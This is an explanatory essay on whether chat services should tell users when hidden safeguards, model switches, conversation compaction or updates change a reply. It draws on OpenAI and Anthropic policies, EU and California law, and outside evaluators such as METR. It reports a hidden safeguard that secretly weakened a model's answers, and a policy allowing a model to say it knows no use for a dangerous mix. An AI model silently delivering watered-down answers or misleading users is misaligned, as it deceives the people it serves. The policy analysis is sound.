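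A notice on the affected reply answers that question. The reason matters too, mainly because it tells the user what to do next. Anthropic invites reports of blocks that seem unrelated to its listed subjects, and offers a verification programme for defensive security work. A user who knows only that "a safety system" acted cannot tell whether either option applies.

OpenAI's newer notices explain less than its older ones. According to an early version of OpenAI's help article on extra checks, some apps still told users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". That message named the subject and implied that earlier requests had contributed to the warning. The newer wording mentions only "additional safety checks", so a user cannot tell whether the current request or earlier activity triggered them.

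The exact threshold is the only item developers have good reason to withhold. It would mean little to the volunteer, and the developer may change it often. Developers can safely publish error rates, because knowing what share of harmless requests a classifier flags doesn't help anyone get past it.

### Changelogs, limits and incident reports

People who want to misuse a system gain very little from learning that a server was busy or that a summary replaced some old messages. Developers' reasons for not disclosing such artifacts are mostly commercial.

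| Disclosure | Users | Researchers | Business customers | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt changelog | See whether a change affected everyone | Can date a change in results | Can retest their products | Competitors learn from it; full prompts may expose weaknesses |
| Compaction notice | Know to restate lost details | Can separate lost text from drift | Can store key instructions elsewhere | Interrupts the chat |
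| Notice of a load-related substitution | Can wait for a quieter hour | Can exclude affected runs | Can move urgent work | Reveals a shortage of capacity |
| Usage limits and a meter | Can plan a long session | Can tell a limit from a safeguard | Can budget | May help people who spread misuse over several accounts |
| Incident report | Learn that a bad result was not their fault | Get a confirmed cause and dates | Can find and redo affected work | Embarrassment; an unrepaired fault may attract attackers |

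A changelog is most useful when it appears before users start looking for an explanation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also lowered the Extended setting by accident. The entry explaining both changes is dated 4 February, the day OpenAI fixed the mistake. By then, users who had chosen Extended for difficult work had been getting shorter thinking than intended for 25 days.

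Developers should also disclose some changes in the conversation itself. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Someone who reopened an old chat the next day could have found the assistant's manner different, with all the earlier messages still on the screen. OpenAI explains the switch in its changelog, but a line in the chat at the point of the change would reach far more people.

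Businesses need more detail than a general announcement of improvements. Chishti and colleagues note that release notes rarely cover the formatting or error handling that a particular application depends on. They cite an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. That model is long out of date, but a formatting change that a human reader would barely notice can still stop a program from working.

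### Why safeguard notices are not enough

A company could report every safeguard action and nothing else. Suppose the volunteer starts with these guesses about her caption: 24% adaptive moderation, 46% drift or chance, and 10% each for compaction, a model update and a weaker model after a usage limit. If she sees no notice from such a company, she can rule out moderation. Her remaining guesses rise to 61% for drift or chance and 13% for each of the other three, which leaves a 39% chance that the company changed something without telling her.

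If the company also notified her of those three changes, the lack of a notice would leave only drift or chance as explanations. She could then ask again, restate the opening date or start a fresh chat without wondering whether the company had removed her earlier messages or switched the model.

Silence is informative only if the notices are complete. If adaptive moderation has probability p and the company reports a share d of its actions, then

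P(moderation | no notice) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 24%, reporting nine in ten actions would lower the probability to 3%, but reporting half would lower it only to 14%. A promise to announce every model change is therefore weaker than it sounds if the company also uses hidden reminders.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model that cannot answer in full should briefly explain why, then help as far as it safely can. If the user has stated a harmful aim, a plain refusal is enough. By default, the model must not mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It should also be forthright about its abilities and actions, especially those that would surprise a reasonable user. A model that gave weaker help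 without telling the user would break that rule.

OpenAI has revised the document since. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a new section named "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The 2025 rule on honesty is a default, so explicit instructions from OpenAI or a company building on its models can override it. OpenAI also states that it may insert system messages that developers do not know about. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it commits to further transparency when it significantly changes model behaviour, including through such messages. It encourages companies that use its API to follow the same principle but does not require it. The commitment would therefore cover the volunteer using ChatGPT but might not cover a visitor using the museum's own chatbot, even if both use the same model.

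Models do not always follow the document either. In tests covering all of it, OpenAI found compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall figures don't show how often a model breaks the rules on openness.

Anthropic's constitution is more direct about weakened answers. It says Claude may decline all or part of a task, but should be open about declining and not hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Claude need not give its reasons. It should tell users what it cannot help with, even if the company deploying it would prefer silence, so that they can look elsewhere.

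These rules mainly govern the model. A classifier, router or steering vector acts on the model from outside, and the company's product rules determine whether it tells users. Claude would have violated the constitution if it had chosen to weaken its answers the way Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard did. Anthropic later conceded, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

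Anthropic promises a notice whenever a safeguard switches a Fable request to an Opus model. OpenAI made a narrower promise in the help article, saying it would not silently switch models through the button that offers a faster one. ChatGPT names the active model when asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a switch. None of these disclosures covers inserted reminders or shorter thinking time.

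### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed requirement to explain moderation decisions. Under Article 17, a hosting service must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the service or the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule that applied and how to challenge the decision.

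The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text does not mention chatbots. It defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. Chat services store conversations, so a person whose account is suspended might have a right to a statement of reasons under Article 17. The article is much less likely to cover a cautious reply, because the company has limited its own model's output and has not removed anything the user wrote. A chatbot's search feature could make other parts of the law apply, but Article 17 applies to hosting services.

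Two articles of the EU's AI Act require transparency, but neither entitles the volunteer to an explanation of her caption. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them.

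California has two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must publish their protocol for handling suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These disclosures show that a safeguard exists and how often it is used, without identifying any conversation. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also display a break reminder at least every three hours, so some messages inserted into long chats are legally required.

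SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, around events such as deaths, stolen model weights and loss of control, so a bug that makes a programming assistant forgetful would not qualify.

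Article 19 of the EU's 2019 directive on digital content comes closer to covering a gradual decline in a service. It limits a company's freedom to modify a service during a consumer contract and requires clear notice of modifications. If a change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the consumer must get advance notice and can usually end the contract. However, the article concerns changes to the service, so it would be a poor fit for a single reply.

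None of these laws requires a chat service to tell a user that a safeguard, a reminder, a summary or a busy server changed a particular reply. General rules against misleading customers might apply if a company sold one model and secretly supplied another, but they don't require companies to notify users routinely.

### The case for secrecy

OpenAI makes a detailed argument for concealment in the 2025 Model Spec. A user might guess how to combine three chemicals into a weapon, then ask whether the model knows any use for mixing them in that order. If the model refuses only when the guess is right, its refusal confirms the guess. OpenAI therefore allows the model to answer that it knows of no such use. Each refusal reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

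This is a good reason to protect a dangerous fact, and OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. OpenAI also generally ranks refusing above misleading the user. The argument is much weaker for ordinary work, where a secretly weakened answer can harm the user far more than a missing confirmation.

A notice also doesn't have to reveal what triggered it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the model's confidential instructions contain a certain word. The model declines whether or not the word is there, so its refusal doesn't reveal the answer. A company could likewise show the same notice on every question about a sensitive subject. The volunteer would learn that special rules apply to explosives, without an attacker learning which wording had raised a score. But many users would see a notice when nothing had changed.

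Developers also have reason to limit disclosure when a user is in distress. A person who mentions suicide might take a notice about a "risk classifier" as an accusation and stop talking. Some Claude users reacted similarly to the long conversation reminder.

The wording and timing of a notice can reduce this harm. Anthropic's self-harm banner offers sources of help without diagnosing the user. A company could keep the fuller record in the account settings, where the user could read it later. Saying nothing can also harm users. For example, a novelist's chapter about grief might lead the assistant to treat her as a person in crisis, and she can't correct this if she doesn't know it has happened. Developers could test different notices with users and clinicians before deciding that it is kinder to say nothing.

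### Confidential access for outside evaluators

A developer can let an outside evaluator check details it will not publish, such as the exact rule behind a hidden safeguard. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that external assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "rail free" for models that can produce restricted content. An evaluator with both versions could do what outsiders cannot, which is to run the same harmless conversations through each and count how many replies differ. METR had a different purpose, and began by measuring how well the model handled software tasks. It also worked under a non-disclosure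 agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of a risk report. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark the conclusions that depend on nonpublic evidence, so readers know which ones they cannot check and have to take on trust.

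Both companies widened this access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than company approval of every post, but redactions can still remove important evidence. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

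Evaluators with access to the logs could answer questions about moderation cheaply. To estimate what share of a classifier's flags are wrong, to within 5 percentage points, they would need to review a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

flags. An outsider sending neutral prompts could need tens of millions of replies just to notice that a rare safeguard exists. Evaluators could also check whether notices are complete. If they examined 300 random safeguard actions and every one had produced a notice, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% lacked one, because

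0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

This works only if the log contains every kind of intervention, so evaluators would also need to inspect the software that writes it. The published work has concentrated on severe risks and advanced abilities, and the announced terms don't commit either company to auditing ordinary notices. The volunteer also needs her own record, because she can't learn from an audit what happened to her caption.

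### A notice and a record for one caption

Suppose that the volunteer's question about black powder caused the service to insert a reminder about explosives. The app could display this under the reply:

> Your latest message mentions explosives, so we asked the assistant to take extra care with this reply. Your earlier messages and your account did not affect this decision. You can view the details or ask for a review.

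The details could fit on one screen:

| Field | Entry for turn 60 | What it lets her rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and time | Reply 60-7F3A, 15:42 | A known outage, if the status page lists none at that time |
| Model chosen and model used | The same snapshot | A fallback, or a weaker model after a usage limit |
| Prompt and software version | Unchanged since turn 1 | An update during the session |
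| Reasoning effort | Medium, unchanged | A cut to save time or money |
| History read | Turns 1 to 59, in full | Compaction and truncation |
| Text added | One reminder about explosives | A long conversation reminder, or a safety summary from another chat |
| Safeguard action | Reminder only | A block or an extra check that delayed the reply |
| Basis for the action | Latest message only | Adaptive moderation and account-wide checks |
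| Duration | This reply | The same reminder still being in force at turn 61 |

The record names the subject but gives no score, threshold or trigger word. It would also make it easier to complain. OpenAI already asks users who dispute repeated blocks for the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. With this record, the volunteer could send a single reference instead.

She would learn from this record that the warning came from a fixed safeguard, which would have reacted to the same question at turn 1. The reminder may also have shortened the reply, but it does not explain why the assistant asked for the opening date, because the model had the whole history, including turn 8. That request was probably due to drift or chance.

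If the company's log listed no added text and no safeguard action, the warning would have come from the model itself. It could then be a habit from training, an effect of the long conversation, or chance in how the model samples words. The log could not show which, because all three arise in the same calculation that produces the words. To tell them apart, she or her colleague would have to ask the question again, with and without the earlier conversation.
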